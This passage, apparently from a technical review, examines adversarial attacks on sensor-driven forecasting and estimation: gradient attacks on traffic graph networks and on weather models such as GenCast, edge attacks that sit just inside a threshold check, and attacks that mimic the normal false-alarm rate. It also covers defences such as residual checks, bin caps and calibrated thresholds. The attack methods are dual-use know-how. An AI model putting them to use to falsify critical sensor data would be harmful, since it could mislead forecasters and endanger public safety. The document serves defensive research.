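| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 4.99 | 5.16 | 6.13 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 9.61 | 9.34 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 5.65 | 14.96 |

An attacker who controls a tenth of the sensors can at least double the error of every model. Liu and colleagues describe the rise from 1.98 to 6.13 as a 67.8% degradation because they divide the increase by the attacked error. Divided by the original error, the increase is 211%. The attack also allowed large changes to the data. Speeds ran from 0 to 1 and ε was 0.5, so the attacker could change a reading by half of the full range. Liu and colleagues call such changes imperceptible, but this is hard to accept when traffic on a road suddenly appears to move at half its usual speed.

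Gradient ranking seems to make a very large difference for MTGNN and none for ASTGCN, but the attack in the last column of the table also uses a better search for values. In the other columns, the attacker appears to have computed changes for all 325 sensors and then applied them only at the chosen ones. Liu and colleagues separated the two effects for Graph WaveNet. With the better search, random sensors gave an error of 5.90 and gradient-ranked sensors gave 6.13, only 4% more. With the ordinary search, gradient-ranked sensors gave 4.60, less than the 4.99 for random ones. Choosing sensors by gradient was of little use here unless the attacker also optimised the values for those sensors.

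The results were weaker on a second network, which has 207 sensors in Los Angeles. The error there was already 6.35 without an attack. The same version of the gradient-ranked attack raised it to 7.72, slightly less than random selection, which raised it to 7.89.

Liu and colleagues also varied the share of altered sensors from 0 to 40%. Their method's advantage shrank as the share grew, as one would expect, because all the selection rules must agree once the attacker can alter every sensor. There is little newer evidence on the effect of the number of compromised sensors. Fang and colleagues' 2025 study covered cases with 10 to 45 of 50 sensors compromised, but that year's studies of attacks on weather models mostly varied the size of the changes instead.

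### A bound on the damage

Liu and colleagues also proved an upper bound on how far an attack can move the forecasts. Let C be the maximum degree, meaning the largest number of links at any sensor. Let λ limit the size of the weights in each layer of the network and β the steepness of its activation function. Each layer combines values from up to C neighbours, so it can multiply the overall size of a disturbance by at most λβC. The attack starts as k changes of size at most ε, with a total squared size of at most kε². After L layers,

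‖Z − Z′‖² ≤ (λβC)^(2L) · ε² · k,

where the left-hand side is the squared difference between the normal and attacked outputs, summed over all sensors.

After taking square roots, the bound on the typical change grows with √k, so doubling the number of compromised sensors raises the bound by 41%. The actual damage can still grow in proportion to k while staying within the bound. For the average of N position sensors, the same reasoning gives a bound of ε√(k/N), while the true shift is εk/N, which equals the bound only when the attacker controls every sensor.

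For realistic networks, the bound is usually too loose to be a useful guarantee. With λ = β = 1, C = 5, three layers, and 32 of 325 sensors altered by 0.5, it allows a root mean square change of almost 20 per sensor, although speeds on this scale run only from 0 to 1. The bound does show that a network can be fragile if it has many layers, since a disturbance may grow at each one, or if it has highly connected sensors, which give the disturbance more ways to spread.

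### The attack on GenCast

Most learned weather models take a regular grid of values as input instead of raw sensor readings. Data assimilation produces this grid by merging scattered observations with an earlier forecast, as *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) explains. In *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025), Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck attacked Google's GenCast by altering this grid. GenCast predicts the weather 12 hours ahead from the two latest grids, then feeds each prediction back in to forecast further ahead. In the version they attacked, each grid has 65,160 points and more than five million values.

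GenCast is difficult to attack by gradient because it is a diffusion model, which starts each prediction from random noise and refines it over 40 steps. A backward pass through all 40 would take too much computation. The prediction also depends on the noise, so input changes that work for one random draw may fail for another. Imgrund and colleagues replaced the 40 steps with two and followed the gradient through those. They repeated this 50 times per attack, drawing new noise levels each time, which favours changes that work for many random draws.

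The attack budget requires the noise added to each variable to average zero over the grid, with a standard deviation of at most 0.25% of the background error's standard deviation. The background error is the usual difference between a short-range forecast and the assimilated grid. If that difference were 1 °C for temperature, the typical change could be at most 0.0025 °C.

The attacks targeted 100 locations chosen at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban areas, with a random date in 2022 for each. They aimed to raise the forecasts of wind speed, temperature and rainfall two days ahead. With the full budget, they raised the forecasts on average by 30.7 metres per second of wind, 24.6 °C, and 221 millimetres of rain in 12 hours. A much smaller budget was enough to produce forecasts of extreme weather, defined from the largest departures from normal in the historical record. This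 took about 0.08% of the background error for wind and temperature, and less than 0.05% for rainfall.

The attack could also hide real extreme weather. With changes made two and a half days before the peak, it removed the rain of Cyclone Amphan (2020) from the forecast over the target region and moved the predicted landfall of Hurricane Katrina (2005) away from New Orleans. When Imgrund and colleagues hid part of the 2006 European heat wave, the forecast temperature dropped too far, to 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea in midsummer, which a forecaster would surely have questioned.

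They then tested whether a defender could notice the extra noise in the grid. Even a test given the exact variance of the natural noise detected fewer than 3.1% of the attacks. This figure applies to the smallest changes that produced an extreme forecast, not to the full-budget attack that produced the 24.6 °C figure. The test measured only the total amount of noise, so a test for suspicious patterns in the grid might do better, although the defender would need to know what to look for.

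The budget is meant to represent the influence of one satellite. About 100 weather satellites supply the European forecasting centre's system, so Imgrund and colleagues reason that an average one accounts for at least 1% of the observation error, and they set the limit well below that. The attack changes values across the whole grid, so in the notation used here k equals N and ε is tiny. When they describe the attack as altering less than 0.1% of the measurements, the percentage refers to the size of the changes.

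This makes the result hard to translate into a number of compromised sensors. A real attacker would have to change a satellite's raw observations so that the intended pattern survived assimilation with data from other sources. Imgrund and colleagues did not test this, and acknowledge that an attacker might have to keep manipulating the data as new forecasts replace old ones. Newer end-to-end models may make the number easier to estimate because they forecast directly from raw observations, so an attacker with access to such a model could compute a gradient for each instrument's readings.

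### Tests of other weather models

Arif, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Fails*, attacked FourCastNet, an older weather model from Nvidia. Random noise in the input grid has little effect on the model's average forecast, but changes found by search could make its forecast for the next day resemble conditions four days later. The attack still worked when they changed only one of the 20 input variables, temperature near the ground. When they changed only a patch over South America, the forecast there shifted but didn't match the target. They suspect that the model dilutes a local attack by mixing information from inside and outside the patch.

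Deng and colleagues' cyclone attack covered 285 storms and produced 56% of the false tracks they wanted, compared with 32% for the best existing method. For these results they altered GraphCast's forecasts directly, which would require access to the forecasting system. They also attacked GraphCast's inputs, which is closer to a sensor attack, but did not always succeed. Those input changes could be as large as three standard deviations of a variable, far larger than Imgrund and colleagues allowed.

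In *FABLE*, Deng, Galib and colleagues (2025) tried to change the forecast for chosen places, such as New York, without changing it elsewhere. They tested several attacks on a model of North America with 1,320 grid points, including Liu and colleagues' method of altering only the locations with the largest gradients. A larger budget ε brought the forecast closer to the target in the chosen place but caused more unwanted errors elsewhere. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may therefore have to do less damage than the budget allows.

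Nobody appears to have published a searched attack on several other leading models, including Microsoft's Aurora, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and the European centre's AIFS. *Can AI Weather Models Predict Beyond Two Weeks?* (2026) added several types of noise to the inputs of some of these models and found that Aurora, and to a lesser extent Pangu-Weather, gradually smoothed it away. This is weak evidence of security, since FourCastNet also withstood random noise. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026), a more recent paper on GenCast, instead looks for physically plausible changes to the atmosphere that would alter rainfall, and avoids changes that merely exploit flaws in the model.

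### Many tiny changes or a few large ones

The advantage of a searched attack over random noise grows with the number of inputs. Suppose the output responds roughly linearly to small changes. Random changes with a standard deviation of ε mostly cancel and move the output by about ε‖g‖, where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient. An attacker with the same amount of noise can choose every change to push the output the same way, which moves it by up to ε√n·‖g‖ for n inputs. The attacker's advantage is therefore a factor of √n, which is about seven for the average of 50 sensors and about 3,200 for GenCast's ten million input values.

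This explains how changes of a few thousandths of a degree can matter. Combined as a root sum of squares, GenCast's full budget of 0.25% across ten million values equals a change of about eight standard deviations in a single value. A change that large in one place would probably fail the first quality check, but when it is spread over the grid it is hidden by natural noise.

The same trade-off exists for the 50 position sensors. Moving all 50 readings by 10 centimetres shifts the average by 10 centimetres, and so does moving one reading by 5 metres. If each sensor's noise has a standard deviation of one metre, the 5-metre change is easy to spot at five standard deviations, but the 10-centimetre changes are not. The median would almost completely remove the effect of the single false reading, but it would shift by the full 10 centimetres if all 50 readings moved. The choice of protection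 therefore depends on whether the designer assumes that few sensors are compromised or that the changes are small.

A total measure of the attack's size can hide this difference. Arif and colleagues stress that their changes are smaller overall than the random noise that FourCastNet tolerates: 0.57 times as large when they alter only temperature, and 0.11 times for the patch over South America. But the noise covers all 20 variables at every grid point, while the attacks change far fewer values. Spreading each total over only the values that the attack changes gives a typical change of about 2.5 times the noise for the temperature attack, and about twice the noise for the patch if that attack altered only temperature. If the model's inputs are in units of their standard deviation, as the size of the noise suggests, the temperature attack changes readings by roughly 16 °C, which a forecaster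 would probably notice.

Physical access often determines how many readings an attacker can change and by how much. Someone with a heat source beside one thermometer can make only a few large changes. Deng and colleagues' cyclone study mentions a French investigation into suspected tampering with temperature sensors at Paris Charles de Gaulle Airport, where unusual spikes had coincided with profitable bets on the weather. An attacker inside a data centre might instead be able to change every reading slightly.

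### Why a searched attack gives only a lower bound

Any attack that a search finds is within the budget, so the worst-case error is at least as large as the error that attack causes. It could be much larger, because a gradient search may stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one. The search may also run for too few steps, approximate the gradient poorly or start with the wrong sensors. A failed search is therefore not evidence that no harmful attack exists, except in special cases where the optimal attack is known exactly.

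The GenCast experiments show that a weak search can make a model look safer than it is. Imgrund and colleagues ran two earlier attacks on diffusion models with the same budget as their own. Neither produced extreme wind or rain, and only one produced extreme temperatures. A designer who had tried only these attacks would have rated GenCast as fairly safe. When they removed their own improvements to the gradient and the search steps, their attack's effect on rainfall fell to 18% of its original size. There is no reason to think that their attack is the strongest possible.

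Liu and colleagues' results contain a more direct sign that the search was incomplete. As they raised the limit ε on how far each reading could be changed, the forecasting error first rose and then fell slightly. The true worst-case error can't fall, because every attack allowed under a small limit is also allowed under a larger one. They suspect that cutting changes back to the limit made the attacks less varied. The number of steps was probably a problem too, because five steps of 0.1 couldn't move any reading by more than 0.5, even when the limit was 0.9.

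Protection can also make the search fail while the estimator remains vulnerable. Once a threshold check discards a reading, small changes to that reading no longer affect the estimate, so the gradient for that reading is zero and a simple gradient attack can't determine how to change it. The reading could still do harm just inside the threshold, as Fang and colleagues showed with an informed attacker. A fair test of a protected estimator has to use an attack designed for that protection, ideally with many starting points and different choices of sensors.

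### What full knowledge contributes

An attacker who has the model can compute the whole gradient in one backward pass. Without the model, the attacker has to estimate the gradient by changing inputs and watching the output. Changing them one at a time takes N + 1 queries per step, or 51 for the position sensors and more than ten million for GenCast. Some methods need fewer queries, but Imgrund and colleagues point out that even 1,000 would take about 500 days if a weather service issues a forecast every 12 hours. Deng and colleagues tried a query-based method on the cyclone-tracking program for ten major storms, and it produced none of the tracks they wanted.

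A practical alternative is to train a substitute model, attack that, and use the same false readings on the real one. Liu and colleagues did this with a different traffic model as the substitute, and the error of Graph WaveNet rose from 1.98 to 4.56. When the attacker had full knowledge, including the true future speeds, the error of a separately trained copy rose from 2.03 to 6.47. Secrecy therefore reduced the damage, but the error still more than doubled. Weather models may have little secrecy to rely on, because the developers of GraphCast, GenCast, FourCastNet and Aurora have published their trained models.

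Knowing the model fully doesn't give an attacker control over the sensors, so a search can find readings that nobody could produce in practice. In Hoque and colleagues' power-grid study, the two strongest attacks on the detector cut its score to 0.67 and 0.34, where 1 is perfect. Both attacks altered the detector's input features directly, and Hoque and colleagues consider them infeasible on a real grid. The error a search finds can therefore be smaller than the true worst case for the stated budget and still larger than a real attacker could cause. A better search gets closer to the worst case for that budget, but the result is realistic only if the designer sets the budget by what an attacker can physically do to the sensors.

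## Checking each reading against a prediction

A threshold check limits the size of a false reading without relying on physics, by discarding every reading too far from an expected value. Finding a good expected value is the difficult part, but if the value is roughly right, even an attacker who fully controls 40 of 50 sensors can do only a bounded amount of damage.

### Why recognising normal readings is not enough

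One option is to train an anomaly detector on attack-free recordings. A common type is the autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a sequence of readings into a few numbers and then rebuilds the sequence. It learns to rebuild ordinary journeys accurately but rebuilds others badly, so a large error suggests an attack or a fault. Fang and colleagues point out that such detectors need no examples of attacks and no assumption about k.

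A detector of this kind learns only which journeys are possible, so it does not raise an alarm if a car goes straight on at a junction while the attacker replays the readings of a car that turned left. The resulting error can be as large as the distance between the two valid journeys farthest apart, which Fang and colleagues put at about 3,970 metres for a city the size of Bethlehem, Pennsylvania. More training data would not help, because a better detector would also accept the false journey.

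Narain, Ranganathan and Noubir (2018), in *Security of GPS/INS based On-road Location Tracking Systems*, found the same problem on real road networks, in systems that track a vehicle using both satellite positioning and motion sensors. They tested real and simulated drives in more than ten cities. A vehicle could end up as far as 30 kilometres from its intended destination without raising an alarm, because the reported route was plausible.

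The weakness is less severe if the detector looks at all the sensors together and the attacker controls only some of them, because the false readings then have to be consistent with the genuine ones. *Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (2019) tested this on data from two water distribution systems. Purpose-built false readings still got past the detectors, but replaying old valid data hid an attack less well than they did unless the attacker controlled at least 95% of the inputs.

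Small changes to readings can also escape detection. *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2026) notes that a large network may reconstruct slightly altered readings as accurately as real ones. USAD, a well-known detector, can have trouble detecting attacks that stay within two standard deviations of normal data.

### How the check works

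Fang and colleagues keep the anomaly detector but add a check on whether each reading fits the journey that the vehicle is actually making. At each time step, the simple version works as follows:

1. Group the sensors that measure the same quantity, such as the vehicle's position along one axis.
2. Remove any readings that the anomaly detector flags.
3. Predict what a typical honest sensor in the group should report now, using only readings that the check accepted at earlier steps and, if useful, earlier predictions.
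4. Subtract the prediction from each remaining reading to get its residual.
5. Keep the reading if its residual lies inside a fixed interval, and discard it otherwise.
6. Pass the accepted readings to the estimator.

To set the interval, the designer computes the same residuals on attack-free training data and picks the range that contains β% of them. Fang and colleagues mostly use β = 99.9, so the check discards about one uncompromised reading in a thousand.

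Their predictor is a random forest, which averages the outputs of many decision trees. The number of accepted readings varies from step to step, so they train a separate forest for each possible number of inputs. The check doesn't search over subsets of sensors or require a value of k in advance. It can run before almost any estimator because it only removes some of the inputs.

### Results against an attacker who does not know about the check

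The experiments used vehicle journeys from SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator. Each journey had 150 time steps, and each uncompromised sensor reported the true position plus independent noise. One set of tests used Gaussian noise, and the other used Laplacian noise, which produces large errors more often. Each compromised sensor reported a different journey, picked at random from the simulated ones.

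To test the check separately from the estimator, Fang and colleagues combined the accepted readings by maximum likelihood, which picks the position that makes the readings most probable. That amounts to the average for Gaussian noise and the median for Laplacian noise. They compared the result with the estimator that knows which sensors are honest. The two had the same error, to the precision reported, in every case:

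| Sensors, N | Compromised, k | NRMSE, Gaussian noise | NRMSE, Laplacian noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 2.52 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.80 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 30 | 3.56 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.11 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 40 | 5.03 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.06 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 | 10 | 5.03 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.06 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 10 | 5 | 7.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.43 × 10⁻⁵ |

With ten times as much noise, every error was ten times as large and the two estimators still agreed.

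This was an easy test, though. The noise had a standard deviation of at most about 0.14, while the journeys cover a whole road map, so a randomly chosen false journey would usually be far outside any sensible interval. The prediction also covered only 0.15 seconds (150 steps at the stated rate of one reading per millisecond), in which a car at 50 km/h travels about two metres. Fang and colleagues found no recorded data with enough sensors, so nobody yet knows how well the predictor would work with real traffic and sensor faults.

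They also compared the check with a method built for sparse attacks, which compromise only a limited subset of the sensors. *Sparsity in control problems* (2026), a survey, explains that sparsity is usually assumed because the sensors are spread over a large area and the attacker has limited resources. In this comparison, the attacker added 10,000 to every compromised reading. With 40 of 50 sensors compromised, the check had an error (NRMSE) of 5.03 × 10⁻⁵, compared with 122 for the sparse-attack method and 126 for a second method, which reconstructs the data.

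Those scores are close to the roughly 127 that a plain average would get with no protection, so the sparse method removed almost none of the attack's effect. Fang and colleagues fairly note that it was designed for fewer compromised sensors. But its score was also close to the plain average's with only 10 of 50 sensors compromised (31.0 against about 32), where even a median would have worked. The method may have been a poor match for this data, so the comparison is weak evidence against sparse methods in general. A jump of 10,000 is also the kind of attack that a threshold check handles best.

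### Why this does not break the half limit

The half limit applies only to an estimator that has no reliable information from earlier. Here the predictor supplies that information, so it works like an extra sensor that the attacker can't reach.

Statisticians have studied the same idea for data sets in which most entries are false. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) describes two ways to proceed when half or fewer of the data points are genuine. An algorithm can output a short list of possible answers, one of which is close to the truth, or it can use a small amount of trusted data to choose one answer. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) explains that the two can be combined by first making the list and then using the trusted points to choose from it.

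How much the trusted information helps depends on how precise it is. *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors* (Niazi, Chong and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that starts from a known set of possible states and tracks every state that could still be true. The method works with all but one sensor compromised, as long as the noise has known limits and the state is observable from every group of sensors the same size as the honest group. In the paper's example, the state is a single number whose true value is 4, and the history confines it only to the range from −20 to 20. Two of the three sensors are compromised and report about −6. The method leaves two possible ranges for the value, from −6.12 to −5.90 or from 3.83 to 4.03.

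It can't determine which, because both ranges fit the history. Knowing both ranges may be enough for a safety system that only has to detect whether the state could be dangerous. A system that has to output one number could report the midpoint of the whole range, about −1.05, and be wrong by about 5. A history that confined the value to between 2 and 6 would have ruled out the false readings immediately. Fang and colleagues' check succeeds because its prediction is precise enough to leave only one candidate.

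The prediction also requires reliable past readings, which the defender lacks if the attacker controls most of the sensors from the first reading. An attacker who starts later can still try to shift the prediction gradually, a risk covered in the next section.

### The edge attack

An informed attacker's best reply is to place every false reading just inside one end of the interval, which Fang and colleagues call an edge attack. Let w be half the width of the interval, and suppose that the prediction is correct and the check accepts every honest reading. The average of the accepted readings is then

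ŷ = (1/N) · [k(y + w) + Σ (y + n_i)] = y + (k/N)·w + (1/N) Σ n_i,

where the sums run over the N − k honest sensors. The attack shifts the estimate by (k/N)·w.

With 50 position sensors, σ = 1 metre and w = 4.5 metres, an attacker who controls ten sensors can shift the average by 0.9 metres, compared with a typical error of 0.14 metres when there is no attack. With 40 sensors the shift is 3.6 metres. The shift grows in proportion to k, but even an attacker who controlled every sensor could not shift the average by more than w in one step.

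Fang and colleagues' results for Gaussian noise fit this formula closely when the attacker picks the sensors at random. The table shows the errors they report, converted to multiples of σ.

| Compromised, k of 50 | (k/N)·w for w = 4.5σ | Measured error, random sensors | Measured error, chosen sensors | NRMSE, chosen sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90σ | 0.91σ | 1.32σ | 2.10 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 20 | 1.80σ | 1.80σ | 2.57σ | 4.09 × 10⁻⁴ |
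| 30 | 2.70σ | 2.70σ | 3.85σ | 6.12 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 40 | 3.60σ | 3.58σ | 5.24σ | 8.34 × 10⁻⁴ |

The last two columns are for an attacker who sees the readings first and then takes over the sensors that do the most damage. These have honest readings nearest the opposite end of the interval, which would have pulled the estimate back. The NRMSE again grows nearly linearly, by 2.0 to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ for every ten more sensors. It is 2.25 × 10⁻⁵ without an attack, so compromising 40 sensors chosen this way multiplies it by 37.

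No check can prevent some of that damage. If the attacker takes over the 40 lowest readings, the ten honest ones left are the ten highest, and their average is too high. Even the estimator that is given the list of honest sensors has an NRMSE of 2.21 × 10⁻⁴ in this case. Adding this selection effect to the formula gives about 3.9σ for 40 sensors, still well short of the measured 5.24σ. The reason for the remaining gap is unclear, but accepted false readings may have pulled later predictions in the same direction.

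Fitting the formula to the results gives w = 4.5σ, which is wider than the 3.3σ on each side needed to contain 99.9% of the readings if Gaussian noise were the only source of error. The extra width suggests that the interval also had to allow for a prediction error of roughly 0.9σ. If so, a perfect predictor would have reduced the damage by about a quarter without discarding any more honest readings.

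For Laplacian noise, the damage grows differently because the estimator is in effect a median. With randomly chosen sensors, the NRMSE is 5.76 × 10⁻⁵ for k = 10 and 1.88 × 10⁻⁴ for k = 20, then jumps to 1.35 × 10⁻³ for k = 30 and stays there for k = 40. Once the attacker controls a majority of the sensors, the median is one of the false readings, so its error is the full w. With 30 sensors compromised, an average would have shifted by only 0.6w. The average is therefore the better choice behind this kind of check if the designer expects more than half of the sensors to be compromised, although the median is much safer against a minority.

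### Attacks that copy the false-alarm rate

Control engineers had studied attacks at the threshold well before this. Hashemi, Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems*, analysed a detector that combines all the residuals r into a single score, z = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where Σ describes the usual spread of the residuals. The detector raises an alarm when z exceeds a threshold. In a zero-alarm attack, the attacker keeps z at or below the threshold at every step.

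Gaussian noise sets off false alarms from time to time, so an operator used to one alarm in a hundred steps might become suspicious if a zero-alarm attack made the alarms stop. Hashemi and colleagues therefore define a hidden attack, which sets off alarms at exactly the usual rate. This also lets the attacker do more damage, because the false reading can be as large as the attacker likes when it sets off an alarm.

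If a detector only raises alarms and operators have learned to ignore occasional ones, an enormous false reading could reach the estimator once in a hundred steps. This is a good reason to discard suspicious readings instead. Fang and colleagues' check removes any reading outside the interval, so an attacker gains nothing by sending one.

### Choosing the threshold

A narrower interval limits the damage but discards more uncompromised readings. *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks* (2021) credits Urbina and colleagues with pointing out this trade-off between false alarms and the largest undetected damage. The table shows the trade-off for 50 sensors with Gaussian noise and a nearly correct prediction. For narrow intervals, the shift is slightly more than (k/N)·w because the check discards some uncompromised readings, so false ones make up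 a larger share of those that remain.

| Half-width, w | Honest readings discarded | Shift, k = 10 | Shift, k = 40 | Share of a small prediction error that enters the estimate, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28σ | 20% | 0.30σ | 1.07σ | 56% |
| 1.96σ | 5% | 0.41σ | 1.58σ | 24% |
| 3.29σ | 0.1% | 0.66σ | 2.63σ | 1% |
| 4.50σ | under 0.001% | 0.90σ | 3.60σ | under 0.1% |

The last column shows that when there is no attack, most of the added error comes from errors in the prediction. Discarding a fifth of the readings adds little error by itself. But if the prediction is slightly too high, the interval excludes more low readings than high ones, so the average of the remaining readings is also too high. With a narrow interval, the estimate largely follows the prediction.

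If the typical prediction error is below about 0.17σ, the narrowest interval in the table gives a more accurate estimate than the plain average of all 50 sensors, because the prediction adds information. If the prediction error is 0.9σ, the same interval gives a typical error of about 0.5σ, nearly four times the plain average's. The effect of a tight threshold on accuracy when there is no attack therefore depends mainly on the predictor. At β = 99.9%, Fang and colleagues' check had no measurable effect on the nominal error.

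Averages like these can hide a dangerous case. All the sensors are checked against the same prediction, so if it is wrong, for example because the vehicle brakes hard unexpectedly, the check may discard most of the genuine readings at once. An attacker who keeps false readings near the wrong prediction could then supply most of the readings that remain.

Engineers usually choose thresholds by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026). Conformal calibration is more systematic. The designer computes the check's score on clean examples and sets the threshold so that only a chosen fraction ρ of the scores exceed it. If new clean data resemble the old, the false-alarm rate is at most about ρ, whatever the noise distribution.

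*ConfGuard* (2026) uses this method to protect software agents that predict when machines will need maintenance. A poor predictor weakens detection, but the limit on false alarms still holds. The paper also proves that an undetected attack can move the prediction by at most the threshold plus the room that the clean prediction already had. As with the edge attack, a looser threshold allows more damage.

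The guarantee on false alarms assumes that the data are exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't matter. Sensor readings often violate this assumption. For example, traffic at midnight differs from traffic at noon. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins* cites a proof that a common version of the method still works for many time-dependent processes, but with a weaker guarantee. A designer would probably need to recalibrate when conditions change, and would have to be sure the new data were clean.

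Some detectors add up evidence over many steps instead of judging each reading alone. This lets them detect a small but persistent bias, but only after a delay, during which the attacker can do harm. For one such detector, *OT-DETECT* (2026) proves bounds on false alarms, missed attacks and average delay. Raising the threshold improves the bound on false alarms but worsens the other two, and the bound on delay grows roughly in proportion to the threshold.

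### Predicting each sensor from the others

A defender without a reliable history can predict each sensor's reading from the current readings of the others. Ghafouri, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2018), in *Adversarial Regression for Detecting Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied this approach on a simulated chemical plant, the Tennessee-Eastman process. Five of the plant's 41 measurements, including reactor pressure, are critical to safety. They trained a model to predict each critical sensor's reading from the non-critical sensors and the control signals, and raised an alarm if the reading differed from its prediction by more than that sensor's threshold.

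An attacker who falsifies a critical sensor must now alter other sensors too, so that the predictions match the false reading. Ghafouri and colleagues assumed an attacker who has full knowledge and can alter up to k sensors, and looked for the largest change to a critical reading that would set off no alarm. Finding the best attack is NP-hard in general. For linear models, they wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a standard form that existing software can solve. For neural networks, they repeatedly replaced the network with a linear approximation, solved the approximate problem, took a small step, and checked the result against the real network.

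The attacks succeeded against every model. Without protection, a false pressure reading could drive the reactor past its safety limit of 3,000 kilopascals within about two hours, and even with the detectors, the attacker could still falsify readings considerably without being caught. Neural networks predicted the critical sensors' readings more accurately than linear regression but were more vulnerable, often much more so. Averaging a network with a linear model didn't solve the problem. A small residual when there is no attack is therefore a poor guide to security, because the attacker can change both the reading and the inputs used to predict it. Fang and colleagues avoid part of this problem by predicting from readings that the check has already accepted.

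Ghafouri and colleagues then changed the thresholds instead of the models. They began with thresholds that gave an average of one false alarm an hour across all the detectors. Their algorithm lowered the threshold of the critical sensor where an undetected attack did the most damage, and raised the threshold of the one where an attack did the least, to keep the total number of false alarms about the same. It then recomputed the attack and repeated the process. For the linear models, this substantially reduced the worst damage without increasing the total number of false alarms. The starting thresholds had allowed too many false alarms on sensors where attacks did little harm, such as the reactor's temperature. Once a designer has corrected this, reducing the worst damage further means accepting more false alarms.

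### Peak error when every sensor is compromised

*Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks* (Stafström, Arnström and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who controls all N sensors and whose only constraint is to avoid triggering an alarm. The estimator is an observer, which runs a model of the system and corrects it using each residual. The gain K sets the strength of the correction. A Kalman filter is an observer whose gain minimises the mean squared error for a given level of noise.

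Without an attack, the error e of the observer follows

de/dt = (A − KC)e + disturbances,

where A describes how the system evolves and C what the sensors measure. The term −KCe pulls the estimate back towards the truth. The attacker replaces the readings so that the residual is a signal a of the attacker's choosing, no larger than the alarm threshold ν. The error then follows

de/dt = Ae + disturbances − Ka.

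The correction is gone, and the attacker steers the estimate through the last term. The error can grow without limit if the system is unstable. In a stable system, errors die away on their own, so the peak error stays bounded.

The example is a stable system with two state variables and a Kalman filter. With the alarm threshold set to the lowest value that guarantees no false alarms, the bound on the peak error is 1.22 without an attack and 19.37 with one. About 5.0 of the 19.37 comes from disturbances that the observer no longer corrects, and the other 14.4 from the attacker's signal. No threshold could bring the total down to 1.22, because the disturbances alone contribute more than that. These are upper bounds, but a simulated attack with ordinary random disturbances still disabled a safety filter that relied on the 1.22 bound, and the system entered the unsafe region. When the filter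 used 19.37 instead, the system stayed safe but kept much further from the limit.

Stafström and colleagues call a system attack-robust if its peak error under attack is no larger than its peak error without one. A threshold that rules out false alarms rarely guarantees this. For the two peak errors to be equal, the disturbance that causes the largest error must also cause the largest residual. Otherwise, an attacker can combine the most harmful direction with the largest size the threshold permits, a combination that no natural disturbance produces.

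The designer can lower the threshold or change the gain. The attacker's part of the bound shrinks in proportion to the threshold, so cutting the threshold by a quarter would reduce the bound from 19.37 to about 15.8. In simulations of 1,000 random systems, a cut of that size often added few false alarms, because the largest possible residual occurs very rarely. Changing the gain usually reduces accuracy. For 100 random systems, Stafström and colleagues chose gains that weighed both bounds. These gains brought the bound under attack closer to the nominal bound than a Kalman filter did, but the nominal bound was typically higher.

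A system with one state variable shows why it is hard to avoid this cost. Suppose the state decays at a rate of 0.5 per second, and that the disturbance and the sensor noise are each at most 1. With the threshold just high enough to prevent false alarms, the bounds are:

| Gain, K | Peak error, no attack | Peak error under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 1 | 1.33 | 6.67 |

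With zero gain the observer does not use the sensor, so an attack has no effect. Any higher gain improves the nominal bound and worsens the bound under attack. If the state decayed at a rate of 1 or faster, using the sensor would not improve the nominal bound, so zero gain would protect against attack without worsening that bound.

A more useful case with no loss of nominal accuracy arises when the aim is to detect the attack instead of limiting the peak error. *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) looks for the gain that makes the least detectable harmful bias as visible as possible in the residuals. At the moment the attack begins, the best gain is the Kalman filter's, whichever sensors the attacker holds, so the same gain gives the best nominal accuracy and the best chance of detecting the attack at its start. This result doesn't extend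 to later steps, for which the paper computes the gain separately.

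## Limiting how many readings may agree

The edge attack leaves an obvious trace because it puts every false reading at nearly the same value, close to one end of the interval, where readings from uncompromised sensors are rare. If 40 of the 50 position sensors report between 4.4 and 4.5 metres more than predicted, and the noise has a standard deviation of one metre, something is clearly wrong, even though each reading passes the check on its own. Fang and colleagues therefore add a second stage that limits how many residuals may fall near the same value.

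### How the caps work

The second stage starts with the residuals that passed the prediction check at the current time step. It treats each group of similar sensors separately:

1. Divide the interval into narrow bins. Fang and colleagues use 25.
2. Using attack-free training data, set a cap for each bin that the number of residuals in it stays under with probability α.
3. During operation, count the residuals in each bin.
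4. If a bin holds more than its cap, discard just enough readings to bring it down to the cap.
5. Pass the remaining readings to the estimator.

The check can't tell which readings in a crowded bin are false, but this hardly matters, because they all have nearly the same value.

The designer now has two settings. The first, β, is the share of training residuals that the interval contains, and it controls how far a reading may be from the prediction. The second, α, controls how many readings may agree, and a lower α means lower caps. Because α applies to each bin separately, even a fairly high value affects honest data. With 25 bins and no attack, two or three bins will typically be at or above their caps at any moment if α = 90%, and about 15 will be if α = 40%.

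The numbers in this example are invented. Twenty sensors have residuals between −2.5 and 2.5 metres, sorted into five one-metre bins. To keep the arithmetic simple, each residual takes the value at the centre of its bin.

| Centre of bin (metres) | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest readings now | 1 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
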